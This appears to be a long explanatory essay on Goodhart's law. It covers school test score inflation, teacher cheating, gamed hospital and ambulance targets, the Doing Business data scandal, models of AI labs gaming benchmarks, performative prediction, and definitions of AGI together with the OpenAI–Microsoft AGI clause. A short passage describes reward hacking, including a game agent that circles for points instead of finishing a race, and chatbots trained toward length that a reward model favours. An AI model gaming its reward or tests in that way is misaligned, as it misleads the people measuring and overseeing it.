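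The method also misses manipulation that affects every case equally. If a service starts the clock 30 seconds late on every call, the whole curve shifts and no spike appears. The rules were ambiguous about when the clock started. The share of calls counted as life-threatening also varied between services, from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. Still, bunching is easy to look for wherever a rule sets an exact threshold, such as a legal limit on the computing used to train an AI model.

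### Giving pupils a second test

School tests resemble AI benchmarks more than ambulance response times do, because a test samples only part of what someone can do. A teacher can raise scores by teaching the whole subject or by teaching only what the test covers.

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) was the first detailed attempt to separate the two. The researchers studied eight- and nine-year-olds in a large, poor American city district that agreed to take part only if it wasn't named. Another district had dropped out weeks before the testing, citing the political risk. The participating district had used one commercial test, "Test C", until 1986, then switched to a similar one, "Test B".

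In 1986 the typical school's maths score on Test C was 4.25, slightly above the level for the second month of fourth grade. When the district switched to Test B, the score fell to about 3.7, but by 1990 it was back to about 4.3. That year the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils, and the typical school scored only 3.83. Adjusting for newer national norms lowered this to 3.7, about six months of schooling below the result on Test B. The pupils had apparently become better at Test B without becoming better at maths in general.

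Koretz and colleagues checked several other explanations. Pupils might not have tried hard on a test that didn't count, so one group took an alternative version of Test B, also with nothing at stake. Their scores were within a month of the official ones, which makes low effort an unlikely explanation. The population of some schools had changed, but the average school's had barely changed. Another group took a new maths test covering the same content with different kinds of question. They scored seven months lower than on Test B, even after the researchers used pupils in other districts to adjust for the new test's difficulty. The gaps in reading were smaller, and in one comparison the typical pupil did equally well on both tests.

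Critics have complained about how much depends on this study. *Source of Lake Wobegon* calls the evidence for score inflation "less than abundant" and points out that the district and the tests are unidentified. However, a later study in Texas found a similar pattern with tests that anyone can look up.

Texas used its own exam, the TAAS, to decide which pupils could graduate and to judge teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared it with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which a sample of pupils takes without consequences for anyone. To put both tests on the same scale, the study expressed gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the TAAS, depending on the ethnic group, but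 by only 0.13 to 0.15 on the NAEP, and scores were rising nationally too.

The results were more encouraging in fourth-grade maths, where NAEP scores in Texas rose by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, clearly faster than in the country as a whole. Pupils had improved, though by less than their TAAS scores implied. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the state's testing, because the testing took full effect only in 1994, halfway through that period. In reading, black and Hispanic pupils also appeared to be catching up with white pupils on the TAAS, but not on the NAEP.

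In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found that teachers credited the early gains on Kentucky's new high-stakes test far more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills. This is fairly persuasive because teachers had good reason to credit their own teaching.

### Catching teachers who changed the answers

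Changing pupils' answer sheets is cheating, unlike narrow preparation, which is legal and which many teachers would call sensible. Changing answers also leaves different traces. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for those traces in the Chicago public schools, using every answer that pupils in grades three to eight gave on the city's main exam from 1993 to 2000.

A class whose teacher corrects its answers makes an unusually large gain that year. Since the pupils have learned nothing extra, they make an unusually small gain the next year, unless their next teacher cheats as well. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain against other classes in the same subject, grade and year, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated:

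SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class whose gain ranks 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71, close to the maximum of 2. If an excellent teacher produces the same gain this year and the pupils make ordinary progress the next year, ranking 0.50, the class scores only 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15.

The other indicator was suspicious patterns in pupils' answers. The quickest way to cheat is to correct the same run of questions for many pupils, which leaves blocks of identical answers. Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block least likely to have arisen by chance, given the pupils' records. They also looked for unusually strong agreement between pupils, especially on a few questions, and for classes that got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

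Neither indicator proves cheating, because every year some honest classes have odd gains or answers. Among classes with only moderately suspicious answers, the two indicators were barely related. Jacob and Levitt used those classes to predict how many of the classes with the most suspicious answers would also have extreme swings in scores. The actual number was much higher, and from the excess they estimated that serious cheating happened in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year.

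They also tested the method on invented data. It found no cheating when they shuffled pupils at random into imaginary classes, but when they altered three answers for a quarter of a class, it caught the change only 4 percent of the time. The true rate of cheating was probably higher than they estimated.

In spring 2002 the school system let researchers retest 117 classrooms, 76 of them suspected of cheating, according to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*. The retest took place a few weeks after the original exam, under conditions that ruled out cheating. The classes most likely to have cheated in reading had gained 28.8 points since the previous year, twice the city average of 14.3. On the retest they lost 16.2 of those points. Randomly chosen classes lost only 2.3 points, so an ordinary drop on retesting doesn't explain about 13.9 points of the loss, nearly half of the suspected classes'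 original gain.

Luck on the first test probably doesn't explain these classes' results, because Jacob and Levitt also retested classes with large gains and normal answer patterns, which luck should have affected too. Those classes had gained 20.6 points in reading, and they gained another half point on the retest. The audit therefore cleared good teachers as well as exposing bad ones, since a large gain was not evidence of cheating by itself.

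Different kinds of second test reveal different problems. A supervised repeat of the same exam can expose altered answer sheets, but pupils drilled narrowly for that exam would do well both times. In the district that Koretz and colleagues studied, the alternative version of Test B revealed almost no gap, while the different tests revealed a large one. Similarly, fresh questions in an AI benchmark's usual format can show whether a model memorised the old answers, but only a different kind of task can show whether its skill extends beyond that format.

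Cheating also rose when low scores carried penalties. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it began to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored too low. The rate of suspected cheating on a given test was about 1.1 percent. In classes well below average, the two policies raised it by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points. It didn't rise in classes well above average, where either penalty was unlikely. Probation had this effect even though the city never closed and restaffed an elementary school on probation during those years.

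### What happened to the work nobody measured?

Even a gain that holds up on an audit test may have made something else worse. A major English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to incident reports, 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. The target improved the hospital's recorded performance while making its actual service worse, which is the second half of Campbell's law.

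Comparing the work a target measures with the work it doesn't can show where a gain came from. Suppose an eye clinic sees 60 new patients and 40 follow-up patients a week, and after a target for new patients comes in, it sees 75 new patients a week. If it still sees 40 follow-up patients, it has added 15 appointments. If follow-ups fall to 25, it has only moved appointments from follow-up patients to new ones. If they fall to 35, ten of the 15 extra appointments are new capacity and five came from follow-ups.

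The count gives every appointment equal weight, but five missed follow-ups may do more harm than 15 quicker first visits do good. It is also a fair measure only if the clinic's staff and budget stayed the same. Some hospitals met the emergency target by bringing in extra staff and cancelling operations while officials were measuring performance, so the harm occurred in a different department.

Ambulance services showed a similar pattern. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes "green" patients, who did not need immediate help and were not covered by a target, sometimes waiting several hours. Some patients in urgent need also waited longer than less serious cases that the rules classed as life-threatening. The second finding is stronger evidence of distortion, because an ambulance service should put urgent cases first anyway.

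Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care, which the ratings left out. Patients therefore could not safely treat the stars as a measure of the whole hospital. The finding doesn't show that the targets harmed intensive care, because there may have been no relationship before the targets were introduced either.

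### When the publisher changes the numbers

In all these cases, the people being measured gamed the system. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, had a problem with the people doing the measuring instead.

The World Bank's *Doing Business 2018* ranked China 78th, with a score of 65.3, according to Khusoko's *World Bank Discontinues Ease of Doing Business Report* (2021). In the days before publication, China had been 85th. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for the Bank's board and reported its findings in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021). According to a summary of the findings on niepelt.ch, the first attempts to raise China's rank included adding data for Hong Kong. When these failed, China's figures for starting a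 business, legal rights in borrowing, and paying taxes were changed. The investigators alleged that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, became directly involved. She said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role.

The Bank had an obvious reason to please China. It was negotiating a capital increase while staff drafted the report, and it was counting on a large Chinese contribution, as *The World Bank's Deregulation Guide Goes Down in Flames* points out. The investigation also covered improper changes to the 2020 data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. On September 16, 2021, the World Bank (2021) announced that it was ending the report.

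China rose seven places because the publisher had changed the measure. The rise did not come from better business rules in China, and Chinese officials are not known to have given deceptive answers. Discovering the change required access to earlier drafts and to the staff who had worked on them. Readers of the published ranking had little reason to suspect it, because China had also ranked about 78th the year before.

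## When does a target improve the real thing, and when only the score?

English ambulance services probably got faster under their eight-minute target, and some also altered their recorded response times. The same incentive can produce both results. Economists explain this by supposing that an organisation divides limited effort between doing its work better and looking better on the measure, and then asking where the next hour of effort would benefit it most.

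### Dividing effort between ability and the test

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested in standardised exams.

A small version of their model fits an AI lab. The lab chooses how much effort to put into general ability, g, and how much into test-specific work, t. An example of t is selecting training examples that closely resemble a benchmark's questions, which according to *The Benchmark Trap* has effects similar to memorisation. Suppose both kinds of work raise the score equally, but test-specific work adds only a fifth as much real value:

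s = g + t (score)

v = g + 0.2t (real value)

The lab earns w for each point of score, perhaps through publicity, and u for each unit of real value, through customers who notice how well the model works. Its total cost is (g² + t²)/2, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The lab therefore maximises:

w(g + t) + u(g + 0.2t) − (g² + t²)/2

An extra unit of g earns w + u and costs g, so the lab keeps adding general effort until those are equal. The same reasoning applies to t, which gives:

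g = w + u

t = w + 0.2u

With u fixed at 1, a reward for the score changes the lab's behaviour as follows:

| Reward for score (w) | General effort (g) | Test-specific effort (t) | Score (s) | Real value (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.24 |

The score rises by 2 and real value by 1.2, so the benchmark causes both real improvement and 0.8 of score inflation. The score alone overstates the progress by two thirds, but it would be wrong to conclude that nothing had improved just because the lab trained for the test.

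Real improvement can still cost more than it is worth. The lab's costs rise from 0.52 to 2.72, so society spends 2.2 to gain 1.2 units of real value. The gain justifies the cost only if each unit is worth more than about 1.8 to society, nearly twice what the lab earns from it.

If labs do a lot of test-specific work, their models should look more capable on the benchmarks they advertise than on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared nine benchmarks on which a leading lab had published a score with ten on which none had. Estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the first group, not much larger than the gaps produced by splitting the benchmarks at random. This is evidence against large score inflation confined to advertised benchmarks. However, one published score was enough to put a benchmark in the first group, and a lab that trains its models for one coding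 test may also improve their scores on similar tests it never mentions.

### When test preparation displaces real work

In the example above, more work on the test doesn't make general work any harder. Labs, however, have a limited number of chips and researchers. Suppose a lab has exactly one unit of effort to divide, and test-specific work raises the score twice as fast as general work but adds no real value:

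g + t = 1

s = g + 2t

v = g

General effort now earns w + u per unit and test-specific effort earns 2w. While w is below u, the lab puts all its effort into general ability, and its score and real value are both 1. Once w exceeds u, the lab moves all its effort to the test, so its score doubles to 2 and its real value falls to zero.

Real labs are unlikely to switch so abruptly, and most cases probably lie between these two. We can represent them by adding k × g × t to the cost in the first example, with k between 0 and 1, so that doing more of one kind of work raises the cost of the other. If test-specific work still raises the score twice as fast as general work, a higher reward for the score increases general effort when k is below one half and reduces it when k is above one half. So the harm depends on how much the two kinds of work compete for the same resources and how much faster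 test-specific work raises the score.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that if an important task is hard to measure and competes with one that is easy to measure, the reward for the measurable task should be weaker, and sometimes zero. In their example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes a remodelling job on time, but can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that care, a fixed price works better than a bonus for speed. This assumes the builder will do some careful work without a bonus, just as the lab in the earlier example has some reason to build a useful model even when w is zero.

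Work on one task can also make another easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports a stronger reward for test scores if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking. Similarly, a coding benchmark is a less risky target if practising code also makes a model better at reasoning in general.

The advice to weaken the reward for a high score is hard to apply to AI labs. Their reward comes from customers, investors and the press, so nobody can cancel it the way an employer can cancel a bonus.

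### Making general ability the best way to score

Benchmark designers can still change what earns a high score. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) identifies when a scoring rule can reward useful effort more than shortcuts.

In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score alone, and an hour of looking up homework answers adds 3 points to the homework score alone. Each shortcut raises one score more than studying does, but the teacher can still get students to study, because matching an hour of studying on both scores would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of looking up answers. If the gains simply add up, studying is the best use of a student's time as long as neither the test nor the homework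 counts for more than two thirds of the grade.

If each shortcut added 5, a student could match an hour of studying with 0.4 hours of each, or 48 minutes in total. No weighting would then make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that if a student can replace the desired effort with less of something else and do at least as well on every feature, no rule that rewards better results can induce the desired effort. If the student can't, a weighted sum of the results is enough to induce it.

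This is a good argument for judging AI models on several different benchmarks. Suppose an hour of general training adds 2 points to every benchmark, and an hour of narrow preparation adds 10 to just one. If the benchmarks are equally weighted, narrow preparation raises the total more when there are four of them, but general training raises it more when there are six, by 12 points to 10. The benchmarks have to be different enough that the same narrow preparation doesn't work on all of them. If an hour of practice with multiple-choice questions adds 10 points to each of the six scores, it raises the total by 60, much more than general training does.

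Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects each result. AI evaluators have to guess, and a lab can also change the weights the evaluators chose by leaving weak results out of its announcement. Evaluators could keep the rule secret, but Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that information about a rule tends to leak, which gives insiders an advantage. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this line of work to people who don't fully understand the rule or how their effort affects the result.

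Designers also have to decide how much each question should count, and most just take the average. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapted Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to find better weights. In the simplest case, the best weight for a question is:

b × x / (x + rn)

Here b is the social value of better performance on the question, x is how easily labs can improve it, n is the noise in the result, and r is the lab's aversion to risk. If b is 1, x is 3 and rn is 1, the weight is 0.75. If x is 1 and rn is 3, the weight falls to 0.25, because rewarding a noisy result that labs can hardly improve achieves little.

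Haupt and colleagues also estimated the cheapest way to improve a small language model on each question in a standard collection. Fine-tuning on example answers was cheapest for 50 percent of the questions, at a median cost of $8,500. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, was cheapest for 35 percent. More pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, was cheapest for only 14 percent, at a median cost of $250,000. A plain average across questions therefore encourages labs to work on whatever fine-tuning can fix. Fine-tuning can teach real skills, so the resulting gains aren't necessarily inflation. The costs may also be quite different for the much larger models that leading labs train.

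### Rival labs and changeable tests

The examples so far have one lab responding to a fixed test. In an extension, Haupt and colleagues let two equally able labs compete, with a larger prize for the higher score. In the notation of the first example, each lab then behaves as if:

w = (winner's prize − loser's prize) / (3.54 × noise in the score)

A prize gap of 3.54 and noise of 1 give w = 1, as in the second row of the table. A larger gap or a less noisy test makes both labs work harder on the score. If their reward for real value stays the same, competition can push w above u, at which point a lab with only one unit of effort stops doing real work. Both labs also spend the effort, although only one wins. The extension still simplifies greatly by assuming that each lab chooses its effort once, without seeing how the other is doing.

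Labs may also be able to change the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general model allows for activities that affect a measure without helping whoever relies on it, such as manipulating accounts. Suppose the lab in the first example can also put effort m into persuading a benchmark's maintainers to adopt a more favourable harness or scoring rule. This effort subtracts m²/2 from the lab's payoff and adds m to the score but nothing to real value. The lab chooses m = w, so when w is 1 the score is 4.2 instead of 3.2, and real value stays at 2.24. An audit test would reveal the gap between score and real value, but only a record of changes to the benchmark would show that part of the gap came from those changes rather than from training.

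A benchmark can also lose its value as a target without anyone changing it. In Esposito and Zhang's model (*The Benchmark Ceiling*, 2026), a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best AI models, and less informative the more developers have been able to prepare for it. Once a benchmark is saturated, better AI models hardly raise the score, so it gives labs little reason to keep improving them.

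### Four ways a measure and a goal come apart

These models describe how people respond to rewards, but a high score can mislead even if nobody responds to it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law by their cause, which matters because the remedies differ.

In regressional Goodhart, scores depend partly on luck, so choosing a high score also means choosing good luck. Suppose ability and luck vary equally among models and both follow a bell curve. Models that score ten points above average are then only five points above average in ability, on average, so a lab that picks the best of many submissions will usually overestimate that model's ability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because a careful reader can discount high scores in advance.

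Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions fails at the extremes. *Embedded Agency* compares it to extrapolating beyond one's data. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a well-known AI example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. In normal play, points would presumably be a reasonable guide to progress, but an agent that learned to maximise them went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race.

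Causal Goodhart happens when people act on something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a system that predicts which answers people will prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the reward model learns to favour length. Training a chatbot to score well on that reward model would then make its answers longer but no better.

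In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different goal exploits the measure. For example, a developer who cares more about ranking first than about building a capable model can train the model on a leaderboard's test data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats the datasets as voters and the models as candidates, then calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train on to win. The result shows how vulnerable a leaderboard is to rigging, not how often developers rig it. Keeping the test data secret would help prevent rigging, but luck would still affect the scores.

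Trying harder to raise a score may be useless or even harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and prove that which one applies depends on how often the measure makes very large errors. The highest scores still tend to belong to good systems if such errors are rare enough, but if they are common, the highest scores may come mostly from errors, and choosing the systems that get them can make things worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a measure of what people want leaves out so much, but acknowledges that nobody can observe how these errors are distributed. Its argument therefore supports caution much better than it supports a prediction that any particular benchmark will do harm.

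### Accurate forecasts can still change the outcome

A forecast can also affect AI development if labs act on it. The forecast's accuracy is very weak evidence of whether it had such an effect.

*Performative Prediction*, the 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, gives the standard mathematical treatment. Recall that θ is the predictive model in use and D(θ) is the data that the world produces in response. A loss function, ℓ, gives the penalty for errors. The performative risk of θ is its average loss on the data it helps to create:

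PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is at a stable point if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that this model produces. Retraining on that data would then give back the same model.

Repeated retraining is guaranteed to reach a unique stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can move when θ changes by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For squared-error loss, γ/β equals 1, so the guarantee applies if changing the forecast by one unit moves the outcome by less than one unit.

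Suppose an analyst forecasts each year how many points the best score on that year's new benchmark will rise. Labs don't want to fall behind, so they work harder when the forecast is higher:

actual rise = 10 + 0.5 × published forecast

Suppose a score would rise by 10 points a year with no forecast, and the labs' response to a published forecast adds half the forecast to the rise. If an analyst forecasts 10, the score rises by 15. The next year the analyst forecasts 15 and the rise is 17.5, and a forecast of 17.5 then produces a rise of 18.75. As the forecasts approach 20, they become almost exactly right, but about half of each year's rise happens only because of the forecast.

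The same record could have a different explanation. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models cases in which an outcome moves part of the way from its natural level toward the forecast. If the natural rise is 20 points and the outcome moves halfway, the actual rise is again 10 + 0.5 × forecast. The forecasts and results would be the same as before, but without a forecast the rise would have been 20 points. Telling the two cases apart would require a year in which the analyst published no forecast.

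Forecasts can also fail to converge. If labs responded more strongly, so that the rise was 10 + 1.2 × forecast, successive forecasts would be 10, 22 and 36.4, and would keep growing. Or suppose that labs fail a benchmark whenever the analyst thinks they are likely to pass, because its maintainers then make it harder, and pass it otherwise. Any definite forecast will be wrong. Even so, Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who can randomise can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average. Such forecasts may be useless, because they can fail to explain any of the variation in outcomes.

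A stable forecast does not always have the lowest performative risk, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that it can be far from the best. The 2020 paper illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. If that chance is 0.70 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.50), a forecast of 75 percent is exactly right and has an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of about 83 percent is too high, because the true chance is then only about 77 percent. It still lowers the average error to 0.1833, because it makes heads more likely and the coin more predictable, so an influential forecaster can get a better score by exaggerating.

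This theory leaves out what the labs want. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that the theory makes assumptions about how smoothly people respond, whereas other models start from people's goals. In the benchmark example, the equation would be the same whether the rise came from real improvement or only from test preparation. *Performative Prediction*, the 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, points out that the basic version also assumes the same forecast always produces the same response. That assumption fails when labs learn from earlier contests or get the test changed. De Unánue and Sobrino go further and reject the search for a stable point, arguing that institutions should expect to keep adjusting.

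## Do definitions of AGI and announced goals change what labs do?

A lab that announces a goal is forecasting its own work, so it can do more than any outside analyst to make the forecast come true. The influence of an AGI definition is less obvious, because a definition usually comes without a date or a test, and a lab can endorse it without changing its plans. One way to look for this influence is to work out what a lab would build if it took the definition literally, then check whether labs build that.

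### What each definition would reward

OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A lab that followed this definition would start with well-paid work that software can do, such as programming and accounting, and would have little reason to develop abilities that nobody pays for. It would also have to decide whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, and whether building houses and nursing patients count.

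OpenAI later built a benchmark that comes close to the charter's wording. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which, and the score is usually the share of comparisons in which the model's work is at least as good. Because each task comes with full instructions and the model makes one attempt, GDPval measures the quality of a single piece of office work much better than it measures autonomy.

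In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, which separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. A "Competent" AGI matches at least the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 "Emerging", the lowest level. A lab trying to reach a higher level would work on its models' weak areas, because excelling at a few tasks doesn't raise a system's level.

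OpenAI adopted its own five-level scale in 2024. One of its levels, AI that can do the work of an organisation, does not appear on DeepMind's scale (Fortune, 2024). A lab following OpenAI's scale would put more effort into teams of agents that can run a project together.

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues in October 2025, is the most precise proposal. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They based their score on the human mental abilities listed in Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test results rise and fall together. They divided these abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025,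 scored 57.

GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics but none for storing long-term memories, so a lab trying to raise its score could gain up to ten points by improving memory and none by improving maths. The choice of equal weights favours breadth. A lab that thought reasoning mattered more than hearing could defend different weights and get a different score from the same test results.

The same system can meet one of the three definitions and fall short of another. Suppose a model outperforms nearly all professionals at most desk jobs but remembers nothing from one session to the next. It might satisfy the charter, if those jobs make up most economically valuable work. It could also rank high on DeepMind's scale, since the levels require strong performance on most cognitive tasks rather than all of them. But it couldn't score more than 90 under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition,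 however good it was at everything else.

There is little sign that the ten-domain score guided OpenAI's work over the following year. The launch page for a model OpenAI released in September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with results that include 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, though GPT-5 already had full marks in the maths domain. The page also describes a new memory feature that lets the model keep notes during a long session and search earlier parts of it. This is a step toward the domain where GPT-5 scored zero, but OpenAI presents it as a way to avoid losing details when debugging or rewriting code. Demand from programmers explains the feature at least as well as a definition of AGI does.

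### The contract that depended on AGI

The word "AGI" had clearer consequences once it was in a contract. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) documents several later changes in the companies' public wording. The original AGI clause let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access to its technology if OpenAI's board decided that the company had achieved AGI. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the clause was meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company.

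Accounts differ on how seriously Microsoft took the clause. The Information reported that its executives had few reservations in 2019, when industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy. The Wall Street Journal's sources described more resistance. According to Futurism's summary of their account, some executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but Microsoft agreed to it because it was so far behind in AI.

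Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, and the two companies added a test called "Sufficient AGI". According to The Information's reporting, as Willison quotes it, the test refers to systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft. These profits totalled about $100 billion. Many people describe the test as defining AGI as $100 billion in profit, which is slightly wrong because the systems didn't have to earn the money first. OpenAI's board could make the judgement in advance, but Microsoft had to approve the method. The profit test also supplemented the earlier definition, according to The Decoder's account and its earlier article, *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. The companies hadn't published the agreement, so these details depend on The Information's documents and sources.

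By June 2025 the clause was holding up OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit arm, possibly before selling shares to the public. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent, which Microsoft withheld partly because it wanted the clause removed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that AGI was close. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed such talk as "benchmark-hacking" and proposed 10 percent annual growth in the world economy as a test instead. One compromise under discussion was to replace "AGI" with "artificial superintelligence", which would have raised the threshold.

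In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified such a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies hadn't disclosed the panel's members, its criteria or the definition it would apply. A declaration that the panel rejected would have had no effect on Microsoft's rights, however capable the model was.

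Under the October terms, OpenAI also had to keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year and paid the reported share of 20 percent, verification three years earlier would have saved it $30 billion. OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to prefer a definition that it could meet early, and Microsoft had an equally strong reason to oppose one.

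A joint statement on February 27, 2026 left the contractual definition of AGI and the process unchanged. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published nearly identical announcements of new terms. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, which is the natural reading because declaring AGI no longer stops the payments.

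The clause affected negotiations because it gave each side something to trade or withhold. It is much less clear whether the clause changed any AI system. The contract reportedly barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030, but the ban may have done little to hold back Microsoft's research, since the same reporting describes the company struggling to replicate OpenAI's existing models. OpenAI executives also reportedly discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to build such an agent anyway, so the clause would mainly have changed whether it called the agent AGI.

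### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, about four months after the clause ended. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met their own definition. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he ended the briefing with the words quoted in the headline. On its launch page, OpenAI calls Astra the most intelligent model in the world but doesn't call it AGI. Brockman's remark had no contractual effect. He presented it as a personal view and gave no test for it, so it is hard to see what could have refuted it.

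The launch page has no result for GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) calls this odd, since GDPval is the OpenAI benchmark closest to the company's definition of AGI. OpenAI had used it to promote an earlier model, GPT-5.5, which scored 84.9 percent, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April. Astra may have scored no better, or OpenAI may have preferred tests that show larger differences between models, since a score of 84.9 percent leaves little room for improvement. On AutomationBench, for example, Astra scored 41.4 percent, compared with 18.1 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has published nothing that settles which explanation is right.

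In April, four days before the AGI clause ended, GPT-5.5 already did well against professionals in most GDPval comparisons. Anyone who treated GDPval as a test of the charter's definition could have argued then that OpenAI had met much of it. Brockman made his statement later, at the launch of a model for which OpenAI published no GDPval score. So neither the charter nor the benchmark seems to have determined when he began talking about an AGI era.

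Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said after Astra's release that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published on September 10 by the AGI Society, a research association, finds that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It compares Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These range from Alan Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine can converse like a person, to a set of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality.

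Astra had strong results in reasoning, computer use and science, but nobody had directly tested it on several other abilities in these proposals. For the imitation game, the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. The AGI Society also distinguishes what Astra can do from what OpenAI's systems can do together. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI released a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it, so the proof is impressive evidence about OpenAI's research but not about Astra's ability to find such proofs.

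The clause may previously have discouraged executives from making such claims, and the timing fits. While the contract was in force, a statement by Brockman, OpenAI's president, that the company had reached AGI could have caused trouble in a dispute with Microsoft. After April 2026, such a statement could no longer affect Microsoft's licence or OpenAI's payments, so a lawyer would have had less reason to advise him to avoid the term.

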